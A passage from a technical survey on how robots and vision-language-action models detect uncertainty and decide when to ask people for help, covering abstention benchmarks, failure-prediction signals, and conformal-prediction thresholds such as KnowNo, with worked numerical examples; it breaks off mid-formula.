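A robot can choose a remedy only if it detects that something is missing. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability in robots that answer questions about a home. The researchers showed indoor videos to 50 people and collected 500 questions they would ask a robot. Reviewers judged that 32.4% of the questions could not be answered reliably from the video. The team then built a benchmark, AbstainEQA, with 1,636 questions that a robot should decline to answer and 1,636 that it can answer.

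The questions to decline fall into five types. For each type, the table shows the share that the best of six models and a group of people each correctly declined, and a remedy that would fit the example.

| Problem | Example | Possible remedy | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous reference | What is on the white cabinet? (There are several.) | Ask which one | 10.6% | 88.6% |
| Unavailable information | Who put the vase on the table? | Ask someone who was there | 86.3% | 99.1% |
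| Physical action needed | What is inside the box? | Open it, or have a person open it | 60.9% | 98.7% |
| False assumption | What material is the teddy bear on the bed? (There isn't one.) | Correct the mistake | 39.7% | 94.2% |
| Matter of taste | Is the painting beautiful? | None; no fact would settle it | 15.1% | 75.2% |

The models did worst on ambiguous references, which one short question would resolve. The last two rows don't fit well under unclear instructions, missing facts or missing skills. If there is no teddy bear, the person needs help rather than the robot, because the person is mistaken about the bed.

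Across all five types, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly declined 42.8% of the questions, GPT-4o 32.1%, GPT-5 22.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 1.0%. People correctly declined 91.2%. Two small open models scored 27% and 29%. These models all date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures may not apply to newer ones.

A model may score low because it answers by default, even if it can recognise a question it should decline. Wu and colleagues tested this by telling a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that some questions might require it to abstain. The instruction raised the share of unanswerable questions it declined from 29% to 76%. But the model also declined many more answerable questions, and it still chose correctly between answering and declining about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It had become more cautious without getting much better at telling the two groups apart. With a more detailed instruction,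 a robot system that explores before it answers declined almost everything.

Training on examples raised this share sharply, to 86.5%, but the model had learned which phrases usually appear in unanswerable questions, such as "who" at the start. When the team replaced the images with random ones, the share barely changed, at 85.9%, and a simple word-counting program that saw no images reached the same level. The trained model gave the same response to "What shape is the mirror?" whether the room had one mirror or several. A robot with this flaw would pass a test on similar questions but ask at the wrong moments in a real home, because the need to ask depends on what is in the room.

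Wu and colleagues also let a simulated robot explore before answering. They kept the same target objects but reworded the questions into ones the robot should decline. With the reworded questions, the robot reached its target in 61% of cases, down from 77%, and processed an average of 51 camera frames, up from 36. In a sample of 100 successful runs, 44 paths became longer and 40 became shorter. Questions that required unavailable information or physical action made up 45% of the longer paths but 12.5% of the shorter ones. The robot kept looking for evidence that no viewpoint could provide. Looking further helps only if the missing fact is visible from somewhere, and the robot's software has to estimate whether it is before the robot sets off.

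### Looking before asking

AIUTA, a system for finding objects in unfamiliar buildings, checks what the robot has already seen before asking the user for help. Taioli, Zorzi and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Instance Object Navigation*, give it requests as short as "Find the picture", when the user wants a particular picture and the building may have several. A full description at the start would remove the ambiguity, but the user may not want to write one, and most of its details may turn out unnecessary.

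When the robot detects a picture, a vision-language model describes it. A language model then writes questions about details that the description lacks, and the vision-language model answers them from the same camera image. Such answers can be wrong, so the language model also writes check questions, such as "Is the wall light-blue?", to which the only possible replies are yes, no and "I don't know". The software measures how evenly the model's probabilities are divided among these three replies:

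u = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) / log 3

The value of u is 0 if one reply has all the probability and 1 if all three are equally likely. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give a u of about 0.36, and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give about 0.94. The software removes details whose u is above a threshold.

Next, the language model compares the remaining description with everything the user has said. If they match well, the robot stops, because it has probably found the right picture. If they clearly don't match, the robot moves on. If the comparison is inconclusive, it asks the user an open question and adds the answer to its list of facts. One answer can rule out several pictures the robot hasn't found yet, so questions about distinctive details are the most useful.

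Here the order of the steps separates the causes of doubt. The robot queries the vision-language model when it is unsure what the camera shows, and asks the user when it is unsure what the user wants. The camera check queries the model again about the same image, which can expose an unreliable answer but can't reveal a detail hidden by glare or distance.

Taioli and colleagues tested AIUTA on CoIN-Bench, a set of 1,649 simulated searches, each with about five wrong objects of the same kind as the target. They report that AIUTA found the right object more often, and by more efficient routes, than earlier methods trained on the same data, even though AIUTA needed no training. Most of the tests used a simulated user, which the team found gave results similar to those with real people. The task assumes that the user knows every detail of the object and answers truthfully. It would be harder with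 a user who may not remember the details, such as someone looking for a picture they last saw years ago.

### Weighing help against effort

With UPS, the robot either asks a question or has a person take over, depending on which options remain. Hagenow and Shah's method, REALM, instead estimates how much uncertainty each kind of help would remove and weighs that against the work that help requires. It considers four possibilities: no help, a choice between a few paths, a correction along one direction of movement, and full remote control.

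The software draws 50 possible motions from the policy and measures their spread as entropy, a number that is high when the motions differ widely. It then estimates the entropy that would remain after each kind of help. For a choice between two paths, it sorts the motions into two groups and averages the entropy within each group. If the motions lead towards two separate bins, little entropy remains and a choice is enough. If they fan out evenly, a choice removes much less. For a correction, the software removes the spread along the direction in which the motions vary most. For remote control, it assumes that only the small inaccuracy of the person's hand remains. The value of a kind of help m is

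V(m) = λ × (h_max − h) / (h_max − h_min)

where h is the remaining entropy, averaged over the next few time steps, and h_max and h_min are the highest and lowest values the software allows for. The fraction is 1 if the help removes all the uncertainty it can. The factor λ is smaller for kinds of help that take more effort, and the robot requests the one with the highest value. Hagenow and Shah used a λ of 1 for no help, 0.954 for a choice, 0.885 for a correction and 0.862 for remote control.

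Suppose the fraction is 0.6 without help, 0.95 after a choice, 0.7 after a correction and 1 under remote control. The values are then 0.60, 0.91, 0.62 and 0.86, so the robot offers a choice. If the motions spread out and a choice only brings the fraction to 0.7, the value of offering a choice falls to 0.67 and the robot requests remote control instead. With these settings, the robot never requests remote control when the fraction without help is above 0.862.

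In a simulated two-dimensional navigation task, REALM identified every junction where a choice was appropriate, and it selected the right kind of help in 80% to 87% of the other time steps. Ten people then used it to help a real robot arm pick up a part, fit it into a holder and drop it in the right bin. REALM took significantly less time and human input than a version that requested remote control whenever the motions varied too much. The study found no significant difference in workload or ease of use, and seven of the ten people preferred REALM. All ten completed the task with both versions, so the study does not show that REALM reduces errors. The measure of human input again counts a choice as one unit and each time step of remote control as five.

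The arm in this study had no camera, so it couldn't see where the part lay, how the holder was turned or which bin was correct. Every request therefore arose from a missing fact. REALM still asked for remote control at one point, a correction at another and a choice at a third, because it chooses the type of help based on the shape of the spread, not its cause. This is a sensible way to finish the task with the least effort, but the obvious remedy for an engineer would be to add a camera.

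Hagenow and Shah acknowledge that REALM may ask needlessly when several paths are equally good. It can also fail to ask when it should. In simulation, the policy sometimes reproduced only part of the variety in its training data, so REALM underestimated the uncertainty. The same problem would arise with the left-handed user, because REALM estimates uncertainty only from the motions and not from the instruction. If all the motions go right, they have almost no spread, and the robot puts the block in the wrong hole without asking.

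## Signals that predict a robot's mistakes

To decide when to ask for help, a robot needs a signal that is high when it is about to fail. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, the robot asked for help on 20% of them, and those contained 70% of its errors. Researchers have tried several kinds of signal on trained policies. The best ones come close to that result on the tasks they were built for, but fall well short on new tasks.

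### Scoring a signal

The usual metric is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher value than a randomly chosen successful one. Suppose three failed runs get values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three successful runs get 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The failed run has the higher value in 7 of the 9 pairs, so the AUROC is 78%. Random guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

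The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it doesn't show how often the robot would interrupt someone. For that, researchers report the false-alarm rate (the share of successful runs with an alarm), recall (the share of failures caught) and precision (the share of alarms that are real). Precision also depends on how often the robot fails. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, write it using Bayes' rule:

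precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

where π is the share of runs that fail. Take a detector that catches 80% of failures and raises false alarms in 20% of successes. If half of all runs fail, 80% of its alarms are real. If only 5% fail, 17% are real. Test sets usually contain many failures. For example, *SAFE* (2025), a comparison of failure detectors for VLAs, used 30 failed and 30 successful runs of each task on its real arm. A good robot would therefore produce a much larger share of false alarms in daily use than the same detector produced in such a test.

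### Entropy of the output tokens

Some VLAs, including OpenVLA and π0-FAST, write each movement as a series of tokens, much as a language model writes words. For every token, the model assigns a probability to each possible choice. Entropy, which AIUTA uses in a rescaled form, measures how widely the model spreads those probabilities:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

With four choices at 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, H is 0.24 bits. With all four at 0.25, it is 2 bits.

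A chunk of movement takes many tokens, and the simplest approach is to average their entropies, but the average can hide the one uncertain token that matters. If 19 tokens have an entropy of 0.1 and one has an entropy of 2, the average is 0.195, slightly lower than if all 20 had a harmless 0.2. In π0-FAST, tokens also don't match movements one to one, so it is hard to know which token to watch. Entropy also misses mistakes the policy makes confidently, because it is low in those cases.

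In *SAFE*'s tests on a real arm, four ways of summarising token probabilities had AUROCs between 46% and 54% on new tasks, which is no better than guessing. The related model π0 doesn't produce tokens, so this signal isn't available for it.

### INSIGHT: reading the tokens in order

In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) kept the whole sequence of token-level values instead of averaging it. They fine-tuned π0-FAST on 17 tasks in a toy kitchen and computed four numbers for every token: its entropy, the negative logarithm of the chosen token's probability, and estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The two estimates use the model's raw scores, because converting scores to probabilities discards information. Raw scores of 1 and 1 give the same even split as 10 and 10, although the second pair suggests much more evidence for both choices. Epistemic uncertainty is estimated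 as K / Σ(αₖ + 1), where K is the number of choices and αₖ are their raw scores, which gives 0.5 for the first pair and 0.09 for the second.

A small neural network reads these numbers in order and outputs the probability that the robot needs help at this step. The team trained it in two ways. For step labels, a person marked every step at which the planned movement would not advance the task. For episode labels, the network only learned whether the whole attempt succeeded. It then had to work out which steps mattered, so the team combined the step scores ℓₜ with a formula that approximates their maximum:

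episode score = (1/6) × log Σ exp(6 × ℓₜ)

For step scores of −2, −1 and 2, this gives 2.0, while the average would be −0.3, so one high-scoring step is enough to mark the episode as a failure. Episode labels take much less work to collect than step labels, and they are less subjective, since people can disagree about whether a movement advances a task.

The team recorded 160 attempts at four tasks in familiar scenes, such as lifting a carrot, and 469 attempts at the same tasks with objects that were in new positions or that the robot had never seen. For comparison, they used conformal prediction to set a simple threshold on entropy, aiming to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help. The table shows how often each detector asked for help and what share of the steps needing help it caught. The rates of asking are approximate and were calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall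 that Karli and colleagues report.

| Detector | Familiar: steps with a request | Familiar: needed help caught | Shifted: steps with a request | Shifted: needed help caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSIGHT, step labels | 27% | 78% | 25% | 43% |
| INSIGHT, episode labels | 6% | 19% | 6% | 10% |
| Entropy threshold | 69% | 82% | 71% | 75% |

If a robot asked for help at a random 10% of steps, it would catch about 10% of the steps that need help. Compared with asking at random, the step-label model is very good in familiar scenes. In shifted scenes, it misses more than half of the steps that need help but is still useful, while the entropy threshold is barely better than random.

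The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is misleading here. In shifted scenes, it is 0.53 for the step-label model and 0.56 for the entropy threshold. But about 43% of the steps in those scenes needed help, so a robot that asked at every step would score higher, at 0.60.

A real-time test measured when the robot asked for help. For this test, the team had set the entropy threshold using episode labels, which made the robot ask much less often.

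| Detector | Requests per step, failed episodes | Requests per step, successful episodes | Requests per successful episode | Step of first request, failed episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSIGHT, step labels | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 5.6 |
| INSIGHT, episode labels | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 7.9 |
| Entropy threshold | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 6.9 |

The step-label model separates failed from successful episodes far more clearly than the entropy threshold does. It also triggers requests for help earlier, but the first still comes more than a third of the way through an episode of about 15 steps. It triggers 0.71 requests per successful episode. If the robot succeeded nine times out of ten, almost half of all requests would come in episodes that would have succeeded anyway. The episode-label model triggers few requests, so it rarely interrupts people, but the requests come late. The test does not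 show whether help at these moments would have rescued the failed episodes.

Finally, the team tested the trained detectors on 500 simulated attempts by a different version of π0-FAST at different tasks. The step-label model flagged 39% of the failed episodes after training on familiar scenes only, and 72% after training on the shifted scenes as well. A detector trained on the simulated tasks themselves flagged 91%. It is surprising that a detector trained in a real toy kitchen works in simulation at all. The improvement from adding shifted scenes suggests that variety in the training scenes matters, but the 72% figure had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across repetitions.

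### Why spread is not risk

Engineers can also train several copies of a policy separately, as an ensemble, and measure how much their actions differ. The copies tend to disagree where training data was thin, so their disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty. But they all learn from the same recordings, so if those contain a misleading pattern, all the copies may make the same mistake.

Running several large policies also takes a lot of computation. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) omits ensembles from its comparison for this reason, and because a method that needs less computation had done better in earlier work. The best evidence on ensembles in this setting is therefore Yuan and colleagues' comparison, in which EnsembleDAgger needed more human control than UPS on all three tasks.

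A substitute that takes less computation is to draw several actions from one policy and measure their variance. Suppose a robot has to pick up a mug, and five of its ten sampled motions go to the handle while the other five go to a point on the rim 8 cm away. The variance along the line between those points is 16 cm², although every grasp would work. If all ten motions instead close the gripper 3 cm to the left of the mug, within a millimetre of each other, the variance is at most 0.01 cm², and every grasp misses. A robot that asks for help when the variance exceeds a threshold between these two values would ask only in the first case, where it doesn't need help.

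Sorting the motions into groups first doesn't help, because the two good grasps still form two groups. In *SAFE*'s simulated tests on new tasks, the average AUROC was 69% with grouping and 71% with plain variance. Spread is therefore only loosely related to failure. The most informative kind of spread also depends on the policy. For π0, the spread in where the gripper moved was almost useless (55%), while the spread in whether it opened or closed was much better (75%). For π0-FAST, the spread in position was slightly more informative (80% against 74%).

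Sampling also takes time. Drawing ten actions instead of one made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

### Distance from familiar data

A robot may be more likely to fail in situations unlike those in its training data. Measuring how much a situation differs from that data requires no examples of failure, which helps because engineers can't list every way a robot can fail. Xu and colleagues used this approach in FAIL-Detect, a failure detector for policies that generate movements by gradually turning random noise into actions.

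They compared several ways of measuring how far a new observation is from the training data. The simplest groups the training observations into 64 clusters and measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre. Another, random network distillation, uses two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to copy its output on successful runs. The second network is trained only on familiar inputs, so its copying error is usually larger on unfamiliar ones. The team's own method, logpZO, trains a network to turn familiar observations into random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. An unfamiliar observation tends to land far from the centre of that distribution, and the score is its squared distance from the centre.

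The team tested these scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and wiping up a spill. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes left alone. Guessing would give 50%. The best score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Both figures somewhat overstate the accuracy an engineer could expect, because an engineer would have to choose a score before seeing the results. The team's logpZO performed most consistently.

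Distance can cause false alarms because unfamiliar situations aren't always dangerous. When the robot had to wipe up the spill with a green towel instead of a white or grey one, or fold a crumpled towel, most detectors became much less accurate, and some flagged nearly every run as a failure, including the successful ones. Xu and colleagues point out that the successful runs were often slow and jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. But a VLA is supposed to handle new objects and instructions, and a detector that treats novelty as failure would make it ask for help all the time. Distance can also miss failures in familiar scenes, such as a mug slipping out of the gripper in the robot's usual kitchen. The learned scores sometimes relied on simple cues such as whether the gripper was open, and made little use of the camera images.

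### Comparing successive plans

A policy that outputs actions in chunks usually carries out only the first part of each chunk before planning again. Successive plans overlap in time, so software can check whether they match where they overlap. If one plan has the gripper moving left at a given moment and the next has it moving right at that same moment, something may be wrong.

STAC, an earlier detector that both FAIL-Detect and SAFE use for comparison, samples up to 256 plans each time and compares the two whole sets. This avoids part of the problem with the mug, because a policy that splits its plans evenly between handle and rim both times produces two very similar sets. But in Xu and colleagues' tests, STAC took 1.45 seconds per step, against 0.04 seconds or less for logpZO, and it usually raised its alarm after a successful run would have finished.

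A quicker version compares one plan with the next, but then a harmless switch from handle to rim looks like a fault. Both versions can also miss a frozen robot, since it may keep producing the same useless plan. In *SAFE*'s comparison, the quicker version had an AUROC of 38% on new tasks with a real arm, which is worse than guessing. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) proposes using both distance from the training data, to catch unfamiliar situations, and disagreement between successive plans, adjusted for the robot's speed, to catch erratic movement.

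### Learning from past failures

If recordings of failures are available, engineers can train a classifier on them. The detector in *SAFE* is a small network that computes a failure score from the VLA's internal features, the numbers in its last layer before it produces an action. It is based on the idea that failures in different tasks may produce similar features. In simulation, the features of failed π0-FAST runs clustered in one region, regardless of the task.

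A fair test of such a detector must control for the length of each run. In one of the simulators, successful runs stop as soon as the task is done, while failed runs continue until time runs out, so a detector that only counted seconds would score perfectly. The team therefore cut all runs of a task to the length of the shortest one. They also held some tasks out of training to test the detectors on unseen tasks.

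The table gives AUROCs for one example of each family. The averages in simulation cover up to four combinations of policy and simulator, and not every signal works with every policy. The most important comparisons are with random guessing, which scores 50%, and between the last two columns.

| Signal | Simulation, new tasks | Real arm, familiar tasks | Real arm, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy | 58% | 59% | 54% |
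| Variance of ten sampled actions | 71% | not tested | not tested |
| Distance to past successes and failures | 74% | 80% | 60% |
| logpZO, adapted to internal features | 71% | 64% | 52% |
| Successive plans, one sample each | 74% | 45% | 38% |
| SAFE's classifier | 78% | 87% | 64% |

The classifier scores best in all three columns and takes less than a thousandth of a second per step. But it beats a plain distance measure only modestly, and on new real tasks the 4-point difference is smaller than the variation between repetitions. The real-arm test covered 13 varied tasks, from closing a door to unfolding a cloth, and *SAFE* suggests that their failures have too little in common for the classifier to recognise a new one. This is a serious limitation for a general-purpose robot, which will often receive instructions that nobody has collected failures for.

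### Asking the model how confident it is

Engineers can also prompt a language model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works even if the company that runs the model keeps its internal features and probabilities hidden. *Uncertainty in Action* (Yu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested stated confidence with software agents that carried out 30 tasks in the video game Minecraft, from finding a pig to obtaining a diamond.

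When the prompt only asked for a confidence level, the AUROC was 69% for GPT-4V and 53% and 58% for two smaller models adapted to the game. Asking the models to work through the task step by step first raised the figures to 83%, 64% and 72%. Stated confidence also became more accurate, and for GPT-4V its average gap from actual success shrank from 27 to 16 percentage points. Asking for several possible plans, each with its own probability, helped less. Confidence in what the model saw predicted success better than confidence in its reasoning (79% against 71%).

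An AUROC of 83% is hardly comparable with the similar scores of the best detectors for robot arms, because the tests were so different. The tasks ranged from very easy to very hard, so a model can score well by rating a diamond as harder to get than a pig, whereas a robot has to predict which of its attempts at the same task will fail. Yu and colleagues averaged the confidence over all steps and five attempts, so the final score was available only after the task was over. The agents never had to control a gripper, so the tests did not cover failures such as dropping an object. All three models are several generations old, and newer ones may do better.

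### Whether the warning comes in time

When alarms are scored over a whole run, one can count as correct even if it comes after the robot has dropped an object. Many published examples show alarms this late. FAIL-Detect raised an alarm as a metal square slipped from the gripper in one run, and as both arms dropped a hammer in another. On a real robot arm, SAFE's detector responded after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped. Such alarms can't prevent a drop, but they can bring a person sooner, which is valuable if the robot is stuck.

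Podolinsky and colleagues measured early warning directly. They used an AI model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to mark the point in the videos when each mistake became apparent or a person would have taken over. They counted only alarms raised at or before that point. Their score averages the share of failures caught this way over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%, since few people would tolerate a robot with a higher rate. Random alarms would score about 20 at most.

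Their own detector, VLA-TuG, also uses a VLA's internal features, but it learns only from the part of a failed run before the mistake. Training on the rest would teach it to recognize a mug that has already been dropped, which would do little to help it predict the drop. In their tests on LIBERO-X, a large set of simulated tasks, the detector caught fewer mistakes early when trained with the other ways of labelling failed runs.

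| Test | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks | SAFE's LSTM classifier, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 simulation, π0.5 policy | 75 | 48 | 35 |
| LIBERO-10 simulation, GR00T policy | 71 | 47 | 51 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 68 | 40 | 40 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations of skill and object | 67 | 47 | 41 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 68 | 39 | 30 |
| Real robot | 48 | 26 | 25 |

On new tasks in simulation, VLA-TuG gives a useful number of early warnings. Within LIBERO-X, its lead over SAFE's classifier grows as the new tasks become less like the training tasks. On the real robot, its score on new tasks is only slightly above what random alarms could reach. All of these figures may be too high, because an alarm at the exact moment of the mistake counts as early. A person would need more than one LIBERO-X step, which lasts 0.4 seconds, to understand the scene and take over.

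Some alarms come much earlier. In one of *SAFE*'s simulated tests, the detector flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the detector must have been responding to the starting scene or the instruction. This early warning that the job will be hard is useful because a robot that hasn't picked anything up can wait safely while a person decides. It can't help with a mistake that starts halfway through a run that had been going well. Both people and the detector also struggled to catch runs that looked fine but ran out of time.

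### What the rankings mean for errors

In the example of 1,000 decisions, the robot would get 100 wrong by itself and asks for help on 200. If the scores of right and wrong decisions follow two bell curves of equal width, its requests catch 70 of the errors at an AUROC of about 87%, which SAFE's classifier reached on familiar tasks with a real arm. They would catch about 54 errors at 78%, its average on new tasks in simulation, and about 35 at 64%, its result on new tasks with a real arm. With a person who gets 4 of the 200 wrong, the total error rates would be 3.4%, 5.0% and 6.9%, compared with 8.4% if the robot asked at random.

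These estimates are optimistic because the AUROCs describe whole runs and include alarms that come too late. They still show that current signals are least reliable on new tasks, where robots also fail most. According to *SAFE*, VLAs succeed in 80% to 90% of runs on tasks they have trained on, but only 30% to 60% on new ones. Kim and colleagues list interventions triggered by uncertainty among the immature parts of robot safety. For a new task, an engineer can partly compensate by having the robot ask more often, or by collecting some failures of that task and retraining the detector. Retraining takes 7 seconds for VLA-TuG once the recordings exist.

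## Choosing the threshold for asking, with statistical guarantees

Even with a signal that ranks decisions well, an engineer still has to choose how high it must be before the robot asks for help. Choosing by trial and error leaves the engineer with little idea how often the robot will fail in use. Conformal prediction and risk control are statistical methods that use cases with known outcomes to set a threshold that keeps the failure rate below a limit chosen in advance. Both work only while the robot's later tasks resemble those cases.

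### Conformal prediction with nine cases

The engineer first picks an acceptable failure rate, ε, and collects N calibration cases. Each consists of a scene, an instruction and the right next step. The language model scores the options in every case, and the software records how far the right one fell short of a perfect score:

κ = 1 − score of the right option

The software sorts the N values of κ from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

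k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

This value is called q̂. In use, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q̂.

Suppose ε is 20% and the right options in nine calibration cases scored 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.72, 0.60, 0.44, 0.21 and 0.09. The position k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth-lowest κ is 1 − 0.21 = 0.79. The cut-off for new options is therefore 0.21.

Ren and colleagues use the same cut-off to illustrate their kitchen robot. When a person asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, the plastic bowl scores 0.44 and the metal bowl 0.41. Putting the plastic bowl in the recycling scores 0.08, and putting the metal one in the landfill bin 0.03. The first two options pass, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. In the example with the rotten apple and the dirty sponge, putting the apple in the compost scores 0.56 and throwing away the sponge 0.20. Only the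 apple passes, so the robot acts. If the engineer lowered the cut-off to 0.20 to reduce failures, the sponge would pass too and the robot would ask for help.

The method keeps the right option on the list in at least 80% of new cases. If a new case comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its κ is equally likely to have any rank among the ten values. The right option drops off the list only if its κ is one of the two highest, which happens 20% of the time.

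This argument does not require the scores to be accurate. Ren and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5, an older language model that favoured answers labelled D and E over those labelled A and B. It still met the target of 85% correct plans, but the robot would have needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the team's usual model, PaLM-2L. Poor scores therefore make the robot ask more often rather than make more errors. The robot also asked more often when the team scored each option by the probability of its full wording, which tends to be lower for longer sentences regardless of their meaning. In simulated tasks with vague numbers, such as "a few blocks", it asked every time with this scoring, compared with 79% of the time when the model only had to pick a letter.

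A more obvious method, which works only if the scores are true probabilities, is to add them up, starting with the highest, until the total reaches the target. When Ren and colleagues tried this on a sorting task with a target of 75%, the robot asked at 87% of steps.

The 80% in the example is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, so an unlucky set can produce a cut-off that is too high. To be 99% sure of reaching their target with the set they had, Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and calibrated more strictly. For a target of 85%, their formula requires calibrating for a failure rate of about 11% instead of 15%. Labelling the 400 cases took about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for multi-step tasks.

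Very low failure rates need many more calibration cases. If the engineer wants at most one failure in a thousand but has fewer than 999 calibration cases, k is larger than N and the only safe choice is to keep every option.

### Calibrating on whole tasks

If the right option stays on the list 85% of the time at each of three independent steps, it stays on the list at all three in only 61% of tasks. Ren and colleagues' system, KnowNo, avoids this problem by treating each complete task as one calibration case. A task's score is the lowest score the right option received at any step. If the right options score 0.8, 0.35 and 0.6, the task scores 0.35, and the right option stays on the list at every step as long as the cut-off is no higher than that. The formula for single decisions, applied to these task scores, gives a cut-off for the whole task, which the robot can use at each step.

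The guarantee holds even though a robot's mistakes could take it into scenes unlike any in the calibration set. As long as the right option is on the list, the robot either carries it out or gets it from the person, so the next scene is of the kind engineers calibrated on. Once the right option is missing from the list, the method already counts the task as a failure, whatever happens afterwards.

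Tasks where several next steps are acceptable need an extra rule. For example, it may not matter which item a robot moves first when clearing a table. KnowNo calibrates on the acceptable option with the highest score, and for tasks with several steps, its guarantee holds only if the person picks that option too. Ren and colleagues therefore show the options in order of score and ask the person to choose the highest acceptable one. The guarantee no longer applies if the person picks a different item, even one that is just as good.

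### KnowNo on real robots

In one test, a robot arm sorted three toy food items onto two plates according to the preferences of a simulated person who liked healthy food. The robot's instructions revealed only some of these preferences. In the other, a wheeled robot with an arm carried out single requests in an office kitchen. Some of the requests were ambiguous or potentially unsafe.

| | Sorting food | Office kitchen |
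|---|---|---|
| Target | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plans without help | 41% | 62% |
| Correct plans with KnowNo | 76% | 87% |
| Completed tasks without help | 38% | 51% |
| Completed tasks with KnowNo | 74% | 76% |
| How often the robot asked | 58% of steps, 92% of trials | 67% of cases |

KnowNo came very close to its planning targets and nearly doubled success in the sorting task. But the robot asked for help in almost every sorting trial, averaging between one and two requests for three items. When tuned to produce the same share of correct plans, the method of adding up scores asked for help at 72% of the sorting steps and in 81% of the kitchen cases.

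Ren and colleagues did not include a random-asking control, but its result is easy to calculate for the kitchen task, where each case is a single decision. Suppose the robot asks in a random 67% of cases and the person always supplies the right step. The robot then plans correctly in all of those cases and in 62% of the others, or 67% + 33% × 62% = 87% overall, the same as KnowNo. For the sorting task, a rougher calculation that treats the three decisions as independent gives 71% for random asking, compared with 76% for KnowNo.

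The comparison is somewhat unfair to KnowNo. Its helper sees only the remaining options, about two on average in both tests, and has to halt the robot if the right one is missing. Some of KnowNo's failures are therefore halts, which usually do less harm than wrong actions. Choosing from a short list is also easier than answering an open question. Still, the trials are much better evidence that the threshold meets its target than that the robot asks at the right moments.

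How often the robot asks also depends on how ambiguous the instructions are. In simulation, with a target success rate of 85%, it asked 18% of the time when instructions used unusual names for objects and colours, 69% when they were vague about positions and 79% when they were vague about numbers. Guaranteeing a success rate does not limit the number of questions. KnowNo keeps the list of options as short as possible on average if the scores are true probabilities, but Ren and colleagues point out that this is not the same as asking as rarely as possible.

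### What the guarantee leaves out

KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of the next step, but completing the task also requires the robot to see the scene correctly, among other things. The language model receives only a text description, so if the object detector misses the metal bowl, the description mentions one bowl and the robot has no reason to ask. In the sorting test, the detector had trouble telling peanut butter from a meat patty because both toys were dark. The team avoided using them in the same scene, which was reasonable for a test of planning but means the results don't show how such mistakes would affect the robot's performance.

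The robot also has to carry out the step it chooses. In the kitchen, its movements succeeded about 86% of the time, which explains why the plan was correct in 87% of trials but the task was completed in only 76%, below the 85% target. For some of the harder jobs, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, the team scripted the movements and assumed the objects' positions were known. In the sorting test, they put clear tape on some of the toys, such as the donut and the waffle, so that the suction gripper could hold them. The gripper failed only once in KnowNo's 50 trials.

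Finally, the person has to answer correctly. If the helper in the kitchen had answered 5% of the questions wrong, the share of correct plans would have fallen from 87% to about 84%, just below the target. Asking more questions makes this problem worse, so lowering the cut-off may not make up for an unreliable helper.

The same conditions apply to teams of robots. Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, assume that every movement succeeds and, in the basic version, that the positions of all objects are known. Treating the team as one large robot quickly becomes impractical, because five robots with ten options each have 100,000 joint options. In their system, S-ATLAS, the robots choose one after another, and each robot's language model receives the choices already made. Every robot has its own list of remaining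 options, so a person can see which one needs help. If a list contains more than one option, the team first tries choosing in a different order, because another robot's choice may leave only one option. If more than one still remains after a set number of attempts, a person decides. Wang and colleagues report that this required less help from people than applying KnowNo to the whole team, especially with larger teams and harder missions.

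### Testing thresholds on complete runs

Risk control can account for errors in seeing, moving and helping, because it tests each threshold by running the whole system and counting failed tasks. Liu and colleagues apply it to R2-VLA, a VLA that, at each decision point, finds four moments in recorded demonstrations that look similar to the current scene and gives them to the policy. The policy can still fail when the examples are good. In one simulated run, it received examples of putting a bowl on a cabinet but moved the bowl away from the cabinet.

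A small added network estimates how far the policy's next actions are from an expert's. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the robot asks for help and the expert supplies the actions. Liu and colleagues trained this network partly on misleading examples, such as moments from another task in the same scene. With the π0-FAST policy, this reduced requests from 62% to 49% of decision points and slightly raised the success rate.

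They choose the threshold as follows:

1. Fix ten candidate thresholds in advance.
2. Run 200 complete tasks with each candidate, and record the number of failures and how often the robot asks.
3. Calculate how likely so few failures would be if the true failure rate were exactly at the limit.
4. Keep only the candidates for which this probability is at most 0.005.
5. Of those, use the one with the fewest requests.

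The probability in the third step comes from a binomial test:

p = Pr(B ≤ F)

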